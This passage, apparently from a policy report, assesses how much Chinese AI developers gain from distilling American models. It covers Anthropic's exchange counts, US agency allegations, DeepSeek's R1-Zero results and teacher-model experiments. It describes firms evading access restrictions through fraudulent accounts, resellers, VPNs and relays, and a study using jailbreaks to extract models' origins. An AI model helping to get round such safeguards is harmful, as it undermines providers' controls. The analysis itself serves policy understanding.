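In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of the first channel. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

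The project needed very little from OpenAI because the student, a Chinese model, was already strong and the researchers could reuse the finished examples without querying o1 again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers who are short of computing power, because they can get a difficult answer once and train on it many times. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

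Reuters described the project in November 2026 in an article that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents also included two later projects that involved large companies. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams. GPT-4o was 21 months old by then, so an American model can remain useful for training other models long after it has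 stopped being the best.

In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that military researchers were training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

These reviews show that Chinese researchers train on American outputs and sometimes say so openly, but not what share of Chinese models depends on the practice. Published papers are also a poor guide to how a company trained its best models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a company that ignores those terms has good reason not to write about it.

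### Models as cleaners, graders and programmers

A developer can also use an American model in its own training process. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes two such uses. One is cleaning data, where the American model removes duplicates and junk from pretraining text, or finds subtle reasoning mistakes in example answers before the student model learns from them.

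The other is grading. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a short program can't judge whether a model has translated a large piece of software into another programming language with every feature intact. A developer can have a stronger model score the attempt against a list of criteria, then use that score as the reward. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

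Grading 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions takes 160,000 requests, one per attempt. Grading also requires access for as long as the training lasts, whereas using saved answers does not. A developer can reduce this dependence by collecting a limited number of grades and training its own grading model to imitate them.

There is much less evidence about developers using American models to write their own software. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that coding agents can speed up AI development by writing infrastructure, generating training data and automating evaluations. But when an engineer in Beijing asks Claude to fix a program, the request could be identical whether the engineer wants the fix, a record of it for training a model, or both.

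Foreign developers can also use their own coding models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Fable 5.1 about two months after Fable's release. Without American coding agents, Moonshot would therefore lose only the advantage that the newest American model has over its own.

### What Anthropic has counted

Most of the public figures on the first two channels come from Anthropic, which has published three sets of counts. The first is in its February post on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (a Chinese developer of language and video models). The second is in a letter of 10 June 2026 to two US senators, reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The third is in a long September report, whose figures appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

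An exchange is a request and the model's reply. The daily averages follow from Anthropic's totals and dates.

| Disclosure | Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | – |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | – |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April–5 June | 640,000 |
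| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so all of this traffic would have broken its rules. It says the firms used resellers and fraudulent accounts, about 24,000 accounts in the February cases and almost 25,000 in the June one.

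According to Anthropic, the firms wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek collected its reasoning on many kinds of tasks and had it grade answers. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use and building agents that operate a computer, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. MiniMax focused on coding agents and coordinating tools.

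In its June letter, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic also accused Chinese companies of passing their own users' data to Claude and training on Claude's responses. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) names DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot among those accused. Real users' requests would make good training questions because they resemble the work the student model will have to do.

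DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the June letter.

Anthropic has fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests. It says it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched details of other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax valued the newest model more than an older one, although GPT-4o's long use elsewhere shows that older models also have some value for training others.

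The evidence about what the firms did with the answers is much weaker. Anthropic can count requests, but it can't see which answers a developer used for training or how much the resulting model improved. Resellers also mix these requests with those of ordinary customers, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated them, which outsiders can't check without its logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the February post to argue for export controls on chips.

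The numbers are also a poor record of growth. Alibaba's June and September totals both include the period from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count that period twice. The September figure for DeepSeek is 80 times the February one, but that could reflect a bigger campaign, better detection, or both. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the think tank SCSP's guide to the February and June figures, treats them as lower bounds because they leave out any traffic that Anthropic did not detect.

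The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much text they contained. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February post contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. The total is at most about 1% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained its largest V4 model, but it is a lot for the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning.

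CNAS argues that the text extracted by each of the three firms exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but that depends on the firm. If all the exchanges in the February figures were of similar length, MiniMax would have collected about 20 to 50 times as much text as R1's fine-tuning used. DeepSeek, which usually gets the most press coverage, would have collected 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning total.

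Other American companies have made similar accusations but given fewer figures. According to Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee, OpenAI sent the committee a memo in February accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's reasoning but, according to CNAS, did not say who was responsible. At Lambert's rate, 100,000 prompts would amount to 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens.

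### The American government's accusation

In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling distillation a "fragile" foundation, because American companies were getting better at detecting and preventing it.

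On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory. They alleged that distillation formed "the core -- not merely a supplement" of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

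The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations firm by firm:

- DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024.
- Moonshot began using Claude and GPT in mid-2025 to build its Kimi models, and collected millions of exchanges.
- Alibaba trained Qwen on answers from Claude and GPT-5 towards the end of 2025.
- MiniMax extracted reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning.
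- StepFun sought reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Zhipu extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies also said that the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a DeepSeek model left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation.

The advisory gives the overall scale as "billions of tokens" since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That figure is too vague to add much to Anthropic's counts, which imply well over 100 billion tokens from the February cases alone. Token volume also doesn't establish that distillation is the core of a company's strategy. Establishing that would require knowing what else went into the company's models and how they would have turned out without answers from American models.

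The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" but did not say that the government ordered them. Government documents reviewed by Reuters encouraged distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but contained no instruction to companies to distil American models.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's account of the advisory, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP. China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. Beijing had itself accused American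 developers in July of training on Chinese examples.

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April that large AI companies routinely distil their own models, giving Google's small Gemini Flash models as an example, and that academics distil other companies' models for research (Toner, 2026). American officials object to developers taking a model's outputs at scale, without permission, to build a competitor.

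The two sides disagree more directly about how much foreign developers rely on distillation, which is a separate question from whether the practice is fair or lawful. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

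### Papers and open weights

Foreign developers can learn from published methods without access to closed models. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI researchers later published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute.

American developers can also learn from research published abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples from DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an attempt according to how it compares with other attempts at the same question. American companies can copy these methods as easily as Chinese companies can copy methods from American papers, so published research does less to close a gap than a channel that mainly helps the developer who is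 behind.

Open weights are more useful to a developer than a paper, because the developer can also build on the model or train other models on its answers. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so foreign developers don't need American ones for this. DeepSeek, for example, trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own R1 model.

Chinese open weights can also pass on gains from American closed models. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model's answers, others can train on that developer's model. A company that never sent Claude a request may therefore have benefited from it. This makes dependence on American models harder to measure. It also means that abilities already in a Chinese open-weight model would keep spreading after American releases ended.

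### Knowing that something can be done

Sometimes the most useful thing a developer learns from a competitor is that an idea works. Epoch AI compares this to running a mile in under four minutes, which other runners soon did after Roger Bannister first managed it in 1954. An AI developer with limited compute can run only a few large experiments, so knowing which line of research succeeded keeps it from using them on the others.

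Reasoning models are the best example. OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning and published little about how it had trained the model, but other developers could see that letting a model reason at length greatly improved its results. Several released their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and its rough guess is that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

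It is hard to say how much of R1's speed came from this knowledge. OpenAI was also selling access to o1, and the US agencies date DeepSeek's alleged distillation campaigns to late 2024, between the releases of o1 and R1. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a clearer case. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. They could not have done this by training a chatbot on its answers, though AlphaFold 2 was far smaller and cheaper to build than a current language model.

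An announcement with believable results can be enough to show foreign developers what is possible. Releasing the model makes the claim more convincing because outsiders can test the model, see how long it takes to answer and find out where it fails. If American companies stopped releasing models but kept announcing what their internal models could do, foreign developers would still learn which goals were within reach. The companies would have to keep their results secret too to prevent this.

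Developers who know that a method works still have to figure out how to make it work. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have plenty left to discover for themselves.

### People who change employers

Researchers take knowledge with them when they move, including details that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed. They could still do this if American companies stopped publishing and selling models, and former employees could then be among the few remaining sources of information about how the newest models work.

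Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for France's Mistral, but it doubts that such moves favour trailing developers overall. The American companies also hire from other developers, and they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

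Some transfers are alleged crimes. Axios reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In such cases people take documents as well as what they remember, and this too can happen when no model is for sale.

Chinese companies also have a large supply of researchers at home. EconoTimes cites a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found that 41% of sampled authors at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, worked in China and 34% in the United States. The sample covers people who publish at one conference, so it largely misses the engineers inside companies who know how the strongest models are built.

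## How much of foreign progress comes from training on American outputs?

Anthropic and American officials think distillation explains much of why Chinese models stay within months of American ones. Nathan Lambert and several others think it helps but isn't the main cause. Nobody has measured the effect directly. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. The available evidence comes from smaller experiments, DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, and clues in finished models.

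### The case for a large effect

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent but have kept up only by getting around chip export controls and by distilling American models, which gives them "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost". Anthropic thinks that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with several months today. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the longer lead would come from ending distillation, and it calls compute the most important ingredient in AI development.

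CNAS explains how small gains could build up. A model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it also learns from harder ones. The developer can then use the improved model to produce training data for its successor. Training on American answers lets a developer start each round with a better model. It also saves the developer compute, because American data centres generate the answers. Other Chinese developers can then learn from the resulting model if its weights are open.

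CNAS also argues from the companies' behaviour. They are capable firms in a very competitive market, so distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. That seems right, but it only shows that distillation is worth its cost, which is low. Reseller accounts are much cheaper than a cluster of chips, so a company could sensibly use them for a fairly small improvement.

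The White House made a narrower claim in its April memo, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on selected benchmarks. If so, distillation makes the gap look smaller than it is. This would fit the evidence that open-weight models are further behind on private tests than on public ones, though training aimed at the public tests would produce the same pattern.

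### The case for a modest effect

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert responded to Anthropic's February accusations. Lambert accepts that training on Claude's answers can bring large gains in a field where a developer has no training pipeline of its own, but doesn't think distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' post-training and doubts that its effect could easily be expressed as a number of months.

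In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee published by the Brookings Institution, Chan (2026) says that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. Chan points to Chinese advances in efficiency, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which cuts the compute and memory needed to process text. A developer couldn't learn how to design a more efficient network from a collection of Claude's answers to coding questions.

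The technology blog Interconnected describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of data. American developers pay firms such as Scale and Mercor to have engineers and consultants label and evaluate training data, and China has no comparable industry. CNAS sees this gap as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on American models, while Interconnected thinks it would be fairly easy to fill if there were demand. These views are compatible, because the benefit of training on American models' answers depends on how much better or cheaper they are than the next best source, which could be paid experts or another Chinese model.

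Interconnected also argued that developers inside large technology companies need distillation less because they can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic hadn't accused any of them. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, and its count for Alibaba is the highest for any company it has accused. If that count is right, even a company with plenty of its own data found Claude's answers worth collecting.

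### What a teacher adds at each stage

Example answers matter most in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says fine-tuning sets have typically contained around a million prompts with high-quality answers. These examples introduce patterns of reasoning that later training can build on.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns mainly from its own attempts. Generating those attempts is most of the cost, and a developer can't use Claude's attempts instead. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, shows both why this is and where a teacher can still help. For R1, the model tried each question 16 times. Each attempt received a reward r, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

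A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for all 16 attempts. If four attempts are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

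A teacher is therefore most useful when the model almost never succeeds. Suppose the model gets a type of question right 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If good examples raise the success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 81%, and the model can learn from most of the questions. Raising the success rate further, to 30%, would only increase the chance from 81% to nearly 100%.

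A developer can also get a model started without a teacher, by beginning with easier questions or fine-tuning on the model's own rare successes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model would need about 1,000 attempts for each correct answer, so a teacher could save a lot of compute. But that saving applies only to getting started on a skill, and the developer still has to do the long training run that follows on its own chips.

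### R1-Zero: reasoning without starting examples

DeepSeek tested how far a model could get without starting examples of how to reason. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained from the DeepSeek-V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.

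On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero was a poor product, though, because its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of reasoning. The table compares it with two other models DeepSeek built on the same base. V3 had conventional post-training, and R1 was trained with both example answers and reinforcement learning.

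| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Examples and extra training made R1 much better than R1-Zero at coding and following instructions, but they hardly changed its mathematics score and slightly lowered its science score. An intermediate version trained on a small set of starting examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME. These results suggest that a strong base model can learn to reason about checkable problems without a teacher, and that examples are more important for making the model usable.

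The examples don't have to come from an American model either. DeepSeek says it took R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and used V3 to rewrite more. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't confirm this because DeepSeek didn't publish the training data. US agencies allege that its distillation campaigns began in late 2024. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't be certain, but thought other groups' replications showed that the method probably works without OpenAI's examples.

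R1-Zero's post-training didn't use a teacher model's outputs, but its pretraining data included some American ones. DeepSeek says it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

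DeepSeek ran a second experiment to address part of this problem. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so the base model couldn't have been trained on a reasoning model's output. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Copying from o1 can't explain this result, but ordinary answers from older models such as GPT-4, which were already common online, could have helped.

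The Olmo 3 team has since also trained models by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, after removing any practice questions that appeared in the earlier training data. Its experiments are easier to check because that earlier data is public, so other researchers can search it for text written by AI. They can't do this with DeepSeek's data.

The results also depend on the size of the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with general models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, but the method began to work well at 32 billion and above. A developer with only a small base model may therefore need a teacher model much more than DeepSeek did.

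### Experiments with different teachers

In 2023, imitating a stronger model looked like a weak way to catch up with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style and followed instructions better, but didn't improve much in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The researchers concluded that companies could protect their lead by pretraining powerful base models.

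That result no longer holds for reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. One of them, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Base models had improved since 2023, and R1's examples contained long reasoning that ChatGPT's short answers had lacked.

DeepSeek also tried two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The version trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% and 57.2%. This is good evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs can make a large difference, and that a smaller developer may not be able to get the same results from reinforcement learning at any reasonable cost.

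It is less clear how far this applies to the leading Chinese companies. In this experiment R1, which has 671 billion parameters, taught a much smaller model. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero from its own large base model without a teacher, and it reached nearly the same mathematics score. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu also train large base models, so their position is more like R1-Zero's. But they can learn from American models stronger than their own, and DeepSeek's experiments didn't test an outside teacher with a student that large.

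The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on reasoning data, typically training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples and changing one part of the recipe at a time. Models trained on the outputs of Alibaba's QwQ-32B gained 1.9 points more in code and 2.6 points more in mathematics than those trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ on the tests. Filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference, so the trained models may have learned more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answers.

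*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) found the same thing for agents. The main teacher was GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Training on 100,000 examples raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. So a student can improve a lot without a closed American teacher, although GLM-4.7 may have learned from American models. The choice of tasks also mattered a great deal. Across 95 task sources with the same teacher, the students' scores on a sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%.

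Raoof and colleagues did use one American model, GPT-5, to help select tasks. Choosing the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses raised the average score by about three points compared with random selection, a useful but small gain. This is a rare measurement of how much an American model helps when it is used to select tasks instead of to supply answers.

Closed American models are also at a disadvantage to open models as teachers, because they hide their reasoning while open models show all of theirs. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how much the reasoning matters by training a student model on a teacher's recorded attempts at tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of its tasks when trained with the full reasoning and 33.6% when trained without any. Cutting each passage of reasoning short lowered the success rate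 further, to 31.0% and 26.8%, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought.

Some American developers use open models as teachers. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning model contains about 2.3 million examples from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Lambert, who worked on Olmo, says that teams like this have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. If large Chinese companies have the same trouble, losing access to the newest American model would set them back less than that model's benchmark lead suggests.

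### What the token counts can show

Lambert estimates that the roughly 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is roughly eight to 20 times as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, which had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

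The September figures are much larger. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, comparable to the 1.9 trillion that the K2 Team used to mid-train its largest model. However, the rate is a guess, and counting every request in full could count the same text many times, because agents often resend the record of their earlier work with each new request.

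Even an exact count wouldn't show the effect on the student. Lambert says most distillation uses a lot of tokens to process existing data and produces only a small amount of high-quality text for training. Researchers have also found many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

A small amount of data can also have a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February figures could contain almost as much. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That may be right, since the requests served several purposes and DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, but the small number of exchanges doesn't prove it.

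R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million in total. If Claude had graded each attempt once, 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 3% of the run. This supports Lambert's view that DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or training its own grading model. His argument is weaker for DeepSeek's more recent work, because the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted in July would be enough to grade every attempt in such a run more than twice, though the total doesn't show how many of them were for grading.

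### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models have given answers that name an American company as their developer. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a study, led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's usual behaviour) to ask models about their origins. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

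Lambert considers such statements a natural result of training on another model's text, because the new model learns to reproduce phrases that appear often. But a model can also pick up these phrases from the web, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. The statements show that a model was trained on American outputs, but not whether the developer collected those outputs deliberately or how much the model gained from them.

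Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, could be better evidence of origin because traces of them can survive in another model trained on the text. Cheung reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. That could help establish where some of the training text came from, but it wouldn't measure the benefit either. The question is unsettled even within Cheung's article, where the summary calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models but the conclusion says its role is "not decisive".

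### Do Kimi K3's weaknesses reveal its teacher?

If Chinese models learn mainly from American answers, they should be weakest where American companies withhold those answers. On this reasoning, The Decoder suggests that distillation explains Kimi K3's poor cybersecurity results, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking software. The British and American testers turned off such safeguards for the American models, revealing skills that ordinary customers can hardly access.

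The explanation is plausible, but others fit the scores equally well. Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity, or lacked good practice environments for it. CNAS, which believes distillation has a large effect, also warns that Chinese models' strength in science and software and weakness on abstract puzzles could come either from distillation or from a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills.

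The lag in months also gives the theory little support. UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about the same as their lag in general capability. If withheld answers were the main obstacle, the cybersecurity lag should be clearly longer. The comparison isn't conclusive, because UK AISI made that estimate before it tested K3. Lebovic gives another counterexample, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which was good at cybersecurity even though Chinese developers have been accused of distillation.

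Michael Kratsios of the White House more specifically accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve K3, The Decoder reports. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, which left Moonshot little time to collect the answers, filter them, train on them and finish the rest of its post-training. Lambert thinks Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3. Earlier Claude models could still have contributed, since Anthropic says Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers for months.

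### How large the effect could be

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to estimate how much compute a developer saves through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs did as well on GPQA Diamond as models with several times their pretraining compute. On MATH, an older test, they matched models with a hundred or more times their pretraining compute. This large difference suggests that the gains are partly benchmark-specific.

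Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

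Epoch AI concludes that distillation could make a developer's compute go several times as far across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times as far. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made the two companies' compute go four times as far, they would still be at a disadvantage of more than 2.5 to one. An effect of that size would be very valuable to a company short of chips, but the company would still have to do most of the work of building a competitive model itself.

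The estimate probably overstates what American models contribute. Epoch AI's examples mostly involve a large teacher and a smaller student, but Kimi K3 is itself among the largest open models. The examples also measure the benefit of having a teacher compared with having none. A Chinese developer who could use a strong Chinese open-weight model as the teacher gains only the added benefit of using Claude instead, and the OpenThoughts experiments suggest that the less capable model is sometimes the better teacher.

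## What has happened when access to American models was restricted?

Since 2024, American companies have several times restricted who can use their models or what users can see. If foreign developers depend heavily on those models, their progress should have slowed afterwards. None of these restrictions is a clean test of that, because developers could still get access in other ways and many other things changed at the same time.

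The table covers the three restrictions that are old enough to judge. For each, it compares the best Chinese ECI score at the start of the restriction with the best score six months later, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, Chinese models gained about 12 points a year, so a typical six-month gain is about six points.

| Restriction | Start | Best Chinese model then | Best six months later | Gain |
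|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks API requests from China | July 2024 | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 7.8 |
| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning | September 2024 | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 14.4 |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled firms | September 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 3.4 |

Progress was faster than usual after the first two restrictions and slower after the third. But the first two periods overlap by four months, and individual scores are uncertain by a few points.

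### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, and it blocked the ChatGPT website there from the start. But Chinese developers could often reach the API without disguising their location, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that it would block this traffic. The block took effect on 9 July and also covered other unsupported countries, including Russia and Iran (*OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*). No government had ordered it (GZERO Media, *OpenAI blocks access in China*).

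The block threatened Chinese companies that had built products on OpenAI's models, as well as developers who trained their own models on the outputs. Both groups could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, or a service that relays requests through another country. On 25 June, the day many developers heard about the block, Microsoft published a guide to moving to its Azure cloud service, where Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models. Lu reports that some Azure customers used OpenAI's models to train their own, which Microsoft said was against its terms.

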